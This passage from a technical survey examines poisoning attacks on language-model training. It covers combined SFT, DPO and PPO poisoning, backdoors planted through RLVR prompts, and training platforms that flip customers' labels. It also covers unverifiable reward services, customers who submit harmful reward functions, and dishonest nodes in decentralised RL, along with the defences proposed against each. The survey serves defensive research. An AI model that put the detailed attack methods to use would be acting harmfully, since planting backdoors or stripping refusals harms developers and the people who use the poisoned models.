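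SFT poison reduces the number of poisoned preference pairs the attacker needs but cannot replace them. When clean DPO followed, SFT poison had no effect at any level Sanderson and colleagues tried, so their term "additive" fits the combination of SFT and DPO poison only loosely.

### Poisoning SFT and the reward model together

With PPO, the attack needs poison in both the SFT data and the reward model's data, a combination Sanderson and colleagues call "complementary". On Llama-3 8B, poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs (about 2,130) had almost no effect after clean SFT, and poisoning only the SFT data also failed. When both were poisoned, 22 poisoned SFT examples were enough to produce a clear difference between triggered and ordinary answers.

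This agrees with the account of PPO in the previous section, because the SFT poison makes the model write the harmful answers that a poisoned reward model needs to score. The reward model then keeps PPO from training the behaviour away. More SFT poison also made the triggered answers more harmful, even when the ASR hardly changed.

Rando and Tramèr got a backdoor through PPO by poisoning 5% of the pairs, which seems to conflict with this. But they had also put the same poisoned data into supervised fine-tuning "out of simplicity", so their main experiments combined both attacks as well. They add that the attack also works after clean fine-tuning, so some of the conflict remains. One possible reason is the 4,500 refusal examples in the later experiments. A model trained on that many refusals may write too few harmful answers for PPO to reward.

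Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack completely, even with 2% SFT poison and 10% reward-model poison. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to a "capacity threshold", a minimum model size needed to carry the backdoor through PPO. Yet the same model reached an ASR of 100% with DPO, so it is large enough to learn the association between trigger and compliance. Its resistance must therefore be related to PPO, but the experiments do not identify the cause.

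Evidence from other pipelines on whether larger models are more vulnerable is mixed:

- In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then ran SFT, DPO and RLVR. The ASR grew with model size at every stage. They suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association.
- Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between 7 and 13 billion parameters.
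- Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three models and then fine-tuned them on clean data. The backdoor survived in 8% of tests at 3 billion parameters, 20% at 7 billion and 7% at 30 billion, although the largest model came from a newer family than the other two.

### The single-attacker illusion

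Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" for the mistake of judging each adversary separately. Suppose a developer wants to know how much poison the PPO pipeline tolerates. They poison the SFT data, run the remaining stages on clean data and find no backdoor. A second test, with clean SFT data and a poisoned reward model, also finds none. Both results are correct, but neither test covers the case where the SFT data and the reward model are both poisoned.

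With DPO, testing each stage separately is only partly misleading. The SFT adversary wrongly looks harmless in isolation, but the DPO adversary reached 92.8% on its own. A developer who tested the DPO stage alone at 1.5% poison would have seen the danger, though the test could still be falsely reassuring at lower levels.

In the combined attacks, both datasets contained the same trigger. Attackers unaware of each other would be unlikely to choose the same phrase, so Sanderson and colleagues also tested Llama-3 8B with one trigger in 1% of the SFT refusal examples and a different one in the preference data. The table gives the mean scores from the clean reward model after DPO with 1% poison.

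| Trigger in the prompt | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.14 |
| SFT trigger | 0.44 |
| DPO trigger | −5.23 |

The SFT attacker's trigger lowered scores by 0.7 points, compared with 6.4 for the DPO attacker's. With both triggers in the prompt, scores closely matched those for the DPO trigger alone, so the later stage dominated. With PPO and 3% reward-model poisoning, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the reward-model trigger had almost none. Both attackers wanted the same behaviour, so the test does not show which would succeed if they wanted different behaviours.

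The later round of training is a more likely reason for the SFT trigger's weakness than competition between the triggers. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) planted three triggers in the same training data, and each worked about as well as it did alone. A model can therefore hold several backdoors at once, so competition probably does not explain why the SFT trigger was so weak.

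The sequential threat therefore comes mainly from one attacker who can reach two datasets, or from several who agree on a trigger. Two unconnected attackers would gain much less from each other. Access to two datasets is realistic, since OpenAI's contractors had it and so would a company whose models both write the demonstrations and judge the answers.

### Does clean training remove a backdoor or only silence it?

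Sanderson and colleagues write that clean preference training merely deactivates the SFT backdoor, citing the sharp rise in attack success rate from near zero when the preference data are poisoned too. But this compares separate training runs, one with clean preference training after the poisoned SFT and one with poisoned preference training after it. No model lost its backdoor in clean training and then regained it. The comparison therefore shows only that poisoned preference data can preserve a backdoor that clean data would suppress.

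Their three-stage experiment is a better test. They trained Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B with SFT, then DPO, then PPO, and poisoned 5% of the reward model's pairs throughout. When they also poisoned SFT but kept DPO clean, the backdoor had mostly disappeared before PPO began, and the poisoned reward model did not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO, or during both SFT and DPO, survived into PPO.

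PPO's failure to revive the SFT backdoor is only weak evidence that the backdoor was not dormant. PPO would also fail to revive a dormant backdoor if the model never wrote a harmful answer for the reward model to score. A stronger test would be to fine-tune the cleaned model on a few triggered examples and see whether it learned the backdoor faster than a model that had never had one.

In other studies, clean training has weakened backdoors less. Zhan and colleagues gave programming agents, which are models that edit and run code by themselves, a backdoor that steals credentials. Clean SFT cut the backdoor's ASR from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and clean reinforcement learning afterwards mostly preserved what was left. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), agents kept an ASR above 90% after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. Those backdoors started unusually strong because the attackers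 had poisoned 25% or 50% of the original fine-tuning data.

The subject of the clean data may explain much of the difference. Anthropic's harmlessness pairs train a model against complying with harmful requests, the behaviour that the backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments triggers. Clean programming examples contain no credential theft, so training on them does not discourage it. If this is right, a developer cannot rely on clean training to remove a backdoor whose behaviour the clean data do not cover.

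Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, looked for a way to clean a model without knowing the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping that this also removes the original. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original survived or weakened, or its trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. After the defender trained the second backdoor away, the original had an attack success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

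Huang and colleagues then examined the internal activations of a model that behaved normally again. When the original trigger was present, traces of it still appeared among the tokens that the intermediate layers scored highly, so the model could still partly recognise the trigger. This does not show that the harmful action could return, since a model can detect an unusual input without responding harmfully.

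## Attackers who supply the training prompts or the reward

Because GRPO with a verifier uses no preference labels, Sanderson and colleagues left it out of their experiments and wrote that it has "no injection surface" for someone trying to corrupt alignment training. Unlike Blagoev and colleagues, they assume that trusted machines write the completions. Even with trusted machines, an attacker can still supply the training prompts or control the reward.

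### Poisoned prompts and an honest verifier

*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the prompts alone. The attacker adds tasks to the training set but does not change the verifier, and may not know which model the developer is training. The trigger is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

A mathematics verifier checks only the final answer. Guo and colleagues built tasks in which a model that refuses never gives one, so a refusal receives a reward of 0, while a completion that contains both harmful text and the right answer receives 1.

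These experiments use groups of eight completions. Suppose that one completion complies and solves the problem, and the other seven refuse. GRPO gives the harmful completion an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.65, and each refusal about −0.38. The advantage applies to every token in the completion, so the harmful text becomes more likely along with the correct answer.

A reward can only strengthen what the model already writes, and under PPO this protected models that rarely wrote harmful answers. The poisoned prompts avoid this limit because their wording also makes the model more likely to comply from the start. Before any training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 13.9% of harmful requests that carried the trigger. If it complied that often during training, about 70% of groups of eight completions would contain at least one harmful one. The share with a usable reward would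 be lower, since the harmful completion must also solve the problem.

Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned tasks to about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming problems. They trained five models with GRPO for five passes over the data. The table gives the results for mathematics. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests containing the trigger that received a harmful answer.

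| Model | ASR before training | ASR after clean training | ASR after poisoned training | Benchmark accuracy, clean | Benchmark accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9% | 38.1% |

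The poison made almost no difference to accuracy or to the safety score on prompts without the trigger. For Qwen2.5 7B, that safety score was 33.5 after clean training and 33.2 after poisoned training. A developer who watched only these measures would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

The abstract of *Backdoors in RLVR* reports that safety fell by an average of 73%, and the main text describes the same figure as a rise in harmful responses. Neither description matches the published results, in which the average attack success rate across the 15 combinations of model and task rose 55 percentage points, from 13.9% to 69.0%. The abstract also says that the attack needs less than 2% poisoned data. This is true for the science questions, where the 200 poisoned tasks make up about 1.5% of the training data, but not for mathematics, where they make up about 2.5%.

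Guo and colleagues chose the 200 tasks by trying candidates on Llama 3 models and keeping those that sometimes led to a completion both harmful and correct. When they skipped this check, the ASR of Qwen2.5 7B on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, dropped from 59.0% to 9.3%. Because they selected the tasks on Llama models, the Llama row in the table is a poor test of an attacker who doesn't know the target model. The Qwen and Mistral rows are better evidence that the selected tasks carry over to other models.

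How dangerous the answers appear depends on the judge. On JailbreakBench, one automatic judge counted 59.0% of the backdoored 7B model's answers as successful attacks, and a classifier counted 49.0%. A third judge, which scores harmfulness, gave an average of 30.5. Before the attack, the same model with the trigger in its prompts got 18.0%, 10.0% and 8.8. All three measures rose at least threefold, but the 67.1% in the table is not a reliable estimate of the share of answers that would help a criminal.

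### Why clean data and existing defences did little

Qwen2.5 7B reached an attack success rate of 66.5% when Guo and colleagues trained it on the 200 poisoned tasks alone, and 67.1% when they added all the clean mathematics problems. The clean problems contain no harmful requests, so training on them never rewards the model for refusing one. With a fixed number of passes over the data, adding them also doesn't change how often the model trains on each poisoned task.

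Guo and colleagues found the same when they varied the amount of clean data, and they conclude that the number of poisoned tasks matters more than their share. The Allen Institute for AI used roughly 105,000 prompts for its smaller reasoning model, and 200 tasks would be about 0.2% of them. Applying the result to a set that large is an extrapolation, since the three training sets in these experiments were about a tenth of that size. The poisoned tasks would also produce fewer updates if a developer made one pass over the data instead of five.

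On Qwen2.5 3B, supervised fine-tuning needed fewer poisoned examples to plant a backdoor than reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). With 50 poisoned examples, fine-tuning reached an attack success rate of 67.4% on requests like those in training, close to the 68.9% that RLVR reached with 200. But the RLVR backdoor generalised better, with a success rate of 81.9% on tests of harmful behaviour by agents and in code generation, compared with 38.9% for fine-tuning on 200 examples.

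Guo and colleagues think fine-tuning makes the model memorise particular answers, while reinforcement learning strengthens a wide range of harmful answers that the model generates itself. Rando and Tramèr saw a similar difference between PPO and fine-tuning, which makes the explanation more plausible.

The RLVR backdoor was also harder to suppress than the fine-tuned one. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, two defences made for backdoors, CleanGen and CROW, limited the fine-tuned backdoor to success rates of 28.5% and 23.5%, but the RLVR backdoor still succeeded 57.0% and 61.0% of the time. Two defences that add text to the prompt did no better against the RLVR backdoor.

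Writing out long reasoning gave no protection either. After the mathematics attack, the ASR of a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 rose from 22.5% to 84.2%. Guo and colleagues say that longer reasoning amplifies the attack, because the ASR was 87.0% for the longest chains of thought and 83.0% for the shortest. That four-point gap could easily come from differences between the requests that produced long and short reasoning.

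The attack's main weakness is its long trigger, a set of instructions that Guo and colleagues admit is easier to detect than a short phrase. All four defences act after training, but the developer has better opportunities to stop the attack earlier. A set of mathematics problems would not normally contain harmful requests, so a content filter on the prompts should find many of the poisoned tasks. A developer could also have a safety classifier read the completions and set the reward of any harmful one to zero. If the classifier were accurate, training would no longer reward the model for complying with harmful requests.

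### Verifier errors, reward hacking and false answer keys

By its own standard, the verifier in this attack made no mistakes, because every completion it rewarded had the right answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, describes their accuracy with two numbers. The false positive rate $\rho^+$ is the chance that a wrong completion gets the reward, and the false negative rate $\rho^-$ is the chance that a right one does not. A right completion then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, which leaves a difference of

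$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the model learns only from $J$, the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, $J$ is 0.7. The training signal is weaker, but the verifier still rewards right answers more often than wrong ones. For the poisoned prompts, both error rates can be zero, which makes $J$ equal to 1, so an audit of the verifier's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

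Verifiers make errors even when nobody has tampered with them. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), language models used as judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers tend to reject correct ones. Wrong rejections are especially common in mathematics because a rule-based checker may not recognise a valid answer written in another form. The paper keeps the rule-based checker for speed and uses a small language model to recheck the answers that the checker rejects.

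The formula for $J$ assumes that an error depends only on whether the completion is right. Training can break this assumption even without an adversary. If a checker reliably accepts some type of wrong answer, the model can produce one by chance, receive the reward and then produce more of them. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Checking the Checkers* cites earlier work showing that a model can exploit a reward that only approximates the real goal, and that it eventually over-optimises a learned reward.

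An attacker who corrupts an answer key can choose where the errors fall. Suppose a dataset publisher replaces the reference answers to certain medical questions with a particular false answer. On those questions, the false answer earns 1 and the true one earns 0, so $J$ for that pair is −1. If the model never gives the false answer, every completion in the group earns 0 and the model learns nothing. Careless errors in an answer key mostly waste prompts for this reason, but the model could learn a planted error that resembles a mistake it already makes.

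Reward hacking and a planted error may look identical in a finished model, but they call for different responses. A developer who finds reward hacking can repair the checker and train again. If someone planted the error, the developer must also trace the supplier and recheck everything else from that source, particularly on the subjects the attacker cared about. The attack by Guo and colleagues has features of both, because hostile prompts exploit a verifier that has not been tampered with but checks too little.

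### A training platform that flips its customer's labels

An attacker who controls the reward doesn't need to exploit a flaw in it. One such attacker is a platform that trains models for customers. The customer uploads preference pairs, and the platform trains a reward model on them, runs PPO and returns the finished model. The victims are the customer and anyone who uses the model.

In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh gave an RLHF platform a classifier that searches customers' uploaded data for a chosen topic. The platform then flips some or all of the labels on the preference pairs it finds. It leaves data on other topics unchanged, so it looks normal to most customers. An attacker without a platform could get the same effect by altering a popular open-source training library.

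An attacker who controls the platform has much more power than an annotator with a small batch, because they can flip every label on a topic and don't need a trigger. Comparing annotators' labels wouldn't reveal the change, since the customer's own copy of the data is still correct.

The experiments used 6,192 preference pairs, a quarter of which contained hate speech. The hypothetical customer wanted a model that produced less of it. Flipping every hate-speech label lowered the accuracy of a reward model based on DistilBERT, a small language model, from 65.7% to 59.1%, and that of one based on GPT-2 from 66.7% to 63.4%. The researchers then trained three GPT-2 models of 117 to 762 million parameters with PPO. The scores that a clean reward model gave their answers shifted, mostly downwards. Flipping a quarter of the hate-speech labels, about 6% of the data, was enough to shift the scores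 noticeably.

This is weak evidence about how much harm the attack does. Entezami and Naseh report changes in the distribution of scores, not how often the models wrote hate speech. The clean reward model that supplied the scores was right on only about two pairs in three. The models were also far smaller than those in current use. The result still establishes that corrupted labels can get through the whole pipeline on such a platform. But the customer's lack of control over training is the more general problem, because a platform that can flip labels could also change the loss or edit the weights.

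### A reward service whose scores the developer cannot check

A developer may run the training itself but buy the scores from a company that operates a reward model. The developer sends the company prompts and answers, and the company returns a score for each answer. If the company cheats, the developer is the victim and can't recompute the scores, because the company keeps the model's weights private.

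*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) lists ways the provider could cheat. It could run a cheaper or outdated model, lower the numerical precision, return an old score, or attach a genuine score to the wrong request. The obvious motive for most of these is to save money. But a saboteur could use the same lack of checks to poison the reward directly, by returning false scores for chosen prompts.

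The proposed remedy is to attach a cryptographic proof to each score. The publisher of the reward model first registers a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each request, the provider then proves that those weights produced the score under the agreed numerical settings. An auditor can check the proof without running the model or seeing its full weights.

Tying the proof to the particular request helps detect substitutions. In a comparison on two small models, an ordinary proof of the calculation was still accepted after six kinds of substitution, including a swapped request and a swapped model commitment, while the version by Liao and colleagues rejected all six. On full-sized reward models, their version rejected 13 kinds of tampering in each of three configurations and accepted the valid proofs.

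The proofs are slow to make. On one A100 graphics processor, a complete proof took 49.8 seconds for a 1-billion-parameter reward model and a text of 256 tokens, and 206.1 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens. Tying the calculation to the registered weights took three quarters of the 206.1 seconds. Checking a proof took 1.9 to 5.1 seconds.

Proving each score takes 206 seconds, so proving the scores for a group of 64 completions, the size DeepSeek used, would take about 3.7 hours. Liao and colleagues therefore recommend the method for later audits. A developer could demand proofs for a random sample of scores, and a provider couldn't supply them for false scores. If 1% of the scores were false, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. An attacker who falsified only the 0.1% of scores that involved a trigger would escape the same audit about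 three times in four.

The proof also requires integer arithmetic, which changes the scores slightly. In 200 comparisons per setting, the provable version picked the same answer as the ordinary reward model 93.5% to 99% of the time. Agreement was lowest for the smallest model on texts of 1,024 tokens.

A more serious gap is that the proof covers only what happens after the text is converted into the numbers the model processes. If the provider does the conversion, it could score a different text and still produce a valid proof. The developer can close this gap by doing the conversion itself.

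Even a perfect proof would not make the reward model trustworthy, and Liao and colleagues do not claim that it would. If the registered weights came from the poisoned training that Rando and Tramèr studied, the service could truthfully prove that a backdoored reward model had given a harmful answer a high score.

### A customer who submits a harmful reward function

A customer of a training service can be the attacker rather than the victim. Some companies let customers supply the prompts and the reward function, then generate the completions and update the weights themselves. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a customer could use such a service to remove a model's refusals. The immediate victim is the company, whose servers then host a harmful model, but the people the customer goes on to attack may suffer more.

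They ran the attack on Tinker, a commercial training service. Their environment (the prompts and the reward function) sent harmful requests to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and gave higher rewards to more harmful answers. They estimated that such an attack could cost as little as $20. The table gives a judge model's harmfulness scores on three sets of requests.

| Set of requests | Before training | After training |
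|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (used in the attack) | 5.34 | 53.00 |
| AdvBench | 0.17 | 67.69 |
| HarmBench | 0.25 | 79.20 |

This poisoning needs no backdoor, because the customer wants harmful answers to ordinary requests and has nobody to hide them from. The trained model also gave instructions for a type of software attack that did not appear in the training prompts.

The model's written reasoning also changed from refusing to complying, although the reward function scored only the final answers. This can happen because GRPO gives the reasoning the same advantage as the final answer, though Huang and colleagues call the result surprising.

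GPT-OSS-20B's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware could do the same to it without a training service. A defence at the training service therefore matters most for models with private weights and against attackers who lack the hardware or skill to train a model themselves.

### Testing the reward function with bait

The reward function may run on the customer's computers, where the company can't read it, so Huang and colleagues propose testing it. The company first trains a harmful model. During the customer's training, it replaces some of the completions in a group with answers from this model, called bait, and sends the whole group for scoring. If the bait's average reward is at least as high as that of the other completions, the company reverses the sign of all the rewards in that group. It never uses the bait to update the weights.

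They tested the defence on their own system because Tinker does not let customers change its side of the process. One prompt in five was harmful, and the rest came from a harmless task. When the harmless task was an arithmetic game, the harmfulness score after training was 28.6 without the defence and 6.8 with it, which was about the same as before training. The model learned the game equally well with and without the defence.

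The other two harmless tasks gave less consistent results. The score fell from 59.4 to 14.5 for simulated household chores and from 61.1 to 22.0 for online shopping. Over three runs with the defence, the standard deviations were 11.5 and 14.0, so some runs probably left the model noticeably more harmful than others.

The test missed fewer than 10% of the groups with harmful rewards. Early in training, it also wrongly flagged up to 75% of the harmless groups, because neither the untrained model nor the bait could do the task, so both earned zero. These false alarms did little damage, since reversing a row of zeros changes nothing. The defence added 3.8% to training time and 46.7% to memory use.

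A customer who knows about the defence can try to get around it. Huang and colleagues simulated one who assumes that the most harmful answers are bait and sets their rewards to zero. This raised the share of missed groups to about 30%, but the final model was no more harmful, because the customer had also zeroed the rewards of the model's own most harmful answers and so trained it away from the behaviour he wanted. The trick worked better when each group had one bait answer instead of six, and the harmfulness score then reached 13.7.

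They also prove an upper limit on the chance of missing a harmful reward function:

$$p \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{\min(\varepsilon, G-\varepsilon)\,\beta^2}{2C^2}\right)$$

Here $G$ is the group size, $\varepsilon$ the number of bait answers, $\beta$ the expected lead of the bait over the other completions, and $C$ the maximum reward. With six bait answers in a group of 24, the limit is about 10% even if the bait gets the maximum reward and the other completions get nothing. If the lead is 70% of the maximum, the limit is about 46%. The evidence that the defence works therefore comes from the experiments, which cover only one way of cheating. A customer who could recognise the bait by its style, for example, might avoid zeroing the wrong answers.

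### Environments from outside suppliers

A developer that downloads or buys a training environment is also at risk, because the environment's author may be the attacker. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* notes that in classic reinforcement learning, environment poisoning can also mean changing how the environment responds to an action. For a language model that acts as an agent, this would include false results from a tool or a simulated website.

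The developer in this position has some advantages over a training company, since it can often read the environment's code and can send known bad answers to the reward function before training begins. The test must include the prompts that matter to the attacker, because a reward function may score answers correctly except when a trigger is present.

Bait answers would be a less reliable test for poisoned prompts like those of Guo and colleagues, where the reward function is a verifier that works as intended. It rewards a harmful answer only if the answer also solves the mathematics problem. If the bait doesn't solve the problem, the reward function will pass the test, but training on the prompts will still reward the model for complying. The developer would have to inspect the prompts separately.

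## Decentralised reinforcement learning: who runs the nodes and what they exchange

In decentralised reinforcement learning, nodes with different owners share the training. A node is a machine or participant that does part of the work and exchanges something, such as text, with the others. A malicious participant can write harmful text itself and pass it to other participants, whose models then learn from it, whereas an attacker who supplies only prompts or rewards must wait for the model in training to write that text.

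### Why nodes can work by exchanging text

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating completions and updating the weights. Generation is easy to divide among nodes because each node can answer a prompt without hearing from the others. It can also take most of the computation. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that generation took about four times as much computation as training in a run on a 32-billion-parameter model. This was partly because the system discarded groups of completions whose rewards were all equal, which teach the model nothing, and kept requesting more until it had a full batch of the rest.

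The completions are also small. Blagoev and colleagues train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 32 prompts per step, with 12 completions per prompt and a limit of 1,024 tokens per completion, which makes at most about 393,000 tokens. A token is roughly four English letters, or four bytes, so the whole batch is at most about 1.6 megabytes.

In ordinary distributed training, the machines exchange gradients instead. A gradient holds one number, usually four bytes long, for every weight in the model, so here it would take up 6 gigabytes, about 3,800 times as much as the text. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the gradient would take about eight minutes to send and the text about an eighth of a second. Some decentralised systems do exchange gradients, usually compressed, and they face different attacks.

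The gap in size between completions and gradients is narrower for models that write long reasoning. Jaghouar and colleagues used 4,096 completions per step, which at 10,000 tokens each would be about 160 megabytes of text. A gradient for a model the size of theirs takes up 128 gigabytes, still about 800 times as much.

If one trainer updates the model for everybody, the nodes need to receive the new weights as well as exchange text. Jaghouar and colleagues took 14 minutes on average to send 62 gigabytes of weights to all the nodes. The nodes therefore worked with weights that were at least two steps old. In earlier tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four steps had not slowed learning.

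*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a way to send nodes far less data by sending only the weights that have changed. Models usually run on weights rounded to a 16-bit format, in which a weight changes only if the update exceeds about 1/256 of its size. A weight of 0.01 would need an update of about 0.00004, but a typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. The trainer stores small updates at higher precision until they add up to enough to change the rounded weight. In the paper's tests, about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next. Sending only the changed ones reduced the download for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes, and the nodes still ended up with exactly the trainer's rounded weights.

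### Four systems

People use "distributed" and "decentralised" for systems with very different owners. The company Prime Intellect trained the model INTELLECT-2 with help from outside contributors. RL Swarm, an open platform from another company, Gensyn, runs an algorithm called SAPO (Swarm sAmpling Policy Optimization). *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAPO. Meta built LlamaRL for its own computers and described it in *LlamaRL* (2025). The fourth system, grail, rewards the people who generate completions, according to Templar Research's *grail-v0*.

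| System | Who generates | Who scores | Who updates | Can strangers join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | Outside contributors | The same contributors, with checks by trusted validators | A trusted cluster | Yes |
| RL Swarm (SAPO) | Every node | Every node, for the data it trains on | Every node, for its own model | Yes |
| LlamaRL | Meta's generator machines | Programs placed with the trainer | Meta's trainer machines | No |
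| grail | Outside "miners" | The miners, with checks by validators | A central trainer | Yes |

To join INTELLECT-2, a contributor installed a program that tested the machine, registered it on a public ledger and waited for an invitation. The machine then downloaded the current weights, used them to answer mathematics and programming problems, ran the code that computes rewards and uploaded the results. Validators checked whether the right model had produced the results. If they failed the check, the system penalised the machine and removed it. The finished model scored 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 76.6 for the model it started from, which had already been trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

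In SAPO, each node keeps its own model and its own set of questions with known answers, and there is no central trainer. In each round, a node writes several completions per question and broadcasts some of them as plain text, together with the questions and the correct answers. It then mixes some of its own completions with some from other nodes, scores the mixture and trains on it. Because the nodes share plain text, a model can learn from a completion that it would almost never have written itself.

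Amico and colleagues tested SAPO on eight copies of a half-billion-parameter model. When half of each node's training data came from the others, the copies earned 94% more total reward than copies that trained alone. Some of that gain may come from better selection, since the sharing nodes could discard useless completions from others, while the isolated ones had to use all of their own. When three quarters of the data came from outside, total reward was lower than with half, and performance swung up and down. Amico and colleagues think the worse models' answers hindered the better ones' training. If so, completions from other nodes can harm training even when everyone is honest.

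Thousands of people also contributed machines, some as modest as MacBooks, to an open demonstration. Its nodes picked completions at random, with no filter. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters did better in the swarm than alone after about 175 rounds, but the newer Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters did about equally well either way.

LlamaRL can spread the work over thousands of graphics processors, but a single program controls them all. One group of machines generates completions while another updates the model and sends the new weights back over fast internal links in about two seconds. Meta reports that this made training a 405-billion-parameter model up to 10.7 times faster than with an older type of system. Blagoev and colleagues cite LlamaRL as an example of decentralised training. That description fits how it divides the work, but nobody outside Meta supplies completions, so an attacker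 would have to be an insider or break into the machines.

Other similar frameworks have appeared since. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites LlamaRL alongside RLBoost and AReaL-Hex. RLBoost uses cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time, and AReaL-Hex combines different kinds of graphics processor. A developer can rent all the machines in such a system and still control all the software they run, so neither feature implies that strangers take part.

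### Does any open system pay its participants?

Payment attracts strangers and gives them a reason to cheat. In 2025, Blagoev and two colleagues wrote that they knew of no active decentralised reinforcement learning system with monetary incentives, only a few test deployments. Two of the three work at Gensyn, which runs one of those deployments.

The operators of grail built it to reward participants. It ran on Bittensor, a network that distributes tradable crypto tokens. Miners generated completions, and validators gave each miner a weight that determined its reward. If $s_i$ is miner $i$'s share of the valid completions, then

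$$w_i \propto s_i^4$$

The fourth power is meant to discourage people from posing as several miners. If a miner with 20% of the completions splits them evenly between two identities, each identity has 10% and gets a sixteenth of the original weight, so the two together get an eighth.

The formula also heavily favours large operators. One A100 graphics processor with the standard software produced about 128 completions in each six-minute window, while the top miner produced more than 7,000. The formula would give that miner about 9 million times as much weight. The weights also determine which miners the trainer accepts data from, so a saboteur with no interest in the money would still need a high weight to get completions into training.

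Templar Research reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with grail for 100 windows on the live network solved 47.6% of a set of mathematics problems. Before training, the model solved 12.7% of them with example solutions in its prompt. This was a single run, but it shows that a system that relies on paid strangers can train a small model.

It is unclear whether grail still pays anyone. Covenant AI, the company behind it, announced in April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor, as reported in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). It accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending the flow of tokens to its projects. Steeves replied that he had no power to do that, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He also claimed that Covenant AI's three projects were not running and were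 burning nearly all their tokens, according to index.vn, a less established outlet. If he was right, the miners were earning almost nothing even before the company left.

### Horizontal and vertical training

Blagoev and colleagues distinguish two ways to divide the completions among nodes. In horizontal training, all nodes answer the same prompts, so each prompt's group contains completions from every node. In vertical training, each node chooses its own prompts and generates all the completions in each prompt's group.

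Suppose four nodes need 12 completions for each of 32 prompts, or 384 in total. In the horizontal form, each node writes three of the 12 completions for every prompt. In the vertical form, each node writes all 12 completions for eight prompts and none for the other 24. Each node contributes 96 completions in both forms, so a single dishonest node supplies 25% of the data. Its completions are spread across all 32 groups in the horizontal form, but make up eight entire groups in the vertical form.

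The difference matters because GRPO scores each completion against the rest of its group. Suppose the dishonest node submits three completions that contain unwanted text but have the right final answer. In the horizontal form, their advantage depends on the other nodes' completions. If all nine honest completions are wrong, the dishonest node's three get an advantage of 1.73, but if all nine are right, they get zero. In the vertical form, the node can fill the other nine places with deliberately wrong answers and get 1.73 every time.

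It can also choose prompts that suit its purpose. To teach models a false sum, for example, it needs problems in which that sum comes up naturally.

Both forms have advantages for honest participants. According to Blagoev and colleagues, vertical training doesn't require nodes to agree on prompts, while horizontal training gives more varied answers to each prompt. But horizontal training becomes impractical in a large network. With 12 completions per prompt, at most 12 nodes can contribute to each group, so thousands of nodes would have to split into small teams.

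SAPO is vertical, since each node picks its own questions and writes every completion for them. Its nodes train on a sample of the shared completions, whereas the nodes in the example above train on all 384. If a quarter of the shared pool comes from dishonest nodes and a node draws half its training data from the pool at random, about an eighth of its training data will come from dishonest nodes.

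INTELLECT-2 falls between the two forms. Its contributors reported advantages, which they could calculate only from complete groups of completions, so each contributor apparently wrote whole groups, as in vertical training. But the system picked their prompts, using a formula based on the node's address, the training step and the number of files the node had already submitted. Jaghouar and colleagues introduced this rule to stop contributors from picking easy problems, and it also stops an attacker from picking prompts that suit the attack.

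### Homogeneous and heterogeneous networks

In a homogeneous network, all nodes hold the same model weights. In a heterogeneous network, nodes may hold different weights or different types of model. INTELLECT-2, LlamaRL and grail are homogeneous, although a node may briefly hold older weights while it waits for an update. RL Swarm is heterogeneous.

If all nodes are supposed to use the same model, an honest node can check a suspicious completion by calculating how likely its own copy would be to write it. In a heterogeneous network, an unlikely completion may come from a different model. Amico and colleagues suggest that people could also write completions for a swarm, so a completion written by hand would not break any rule.

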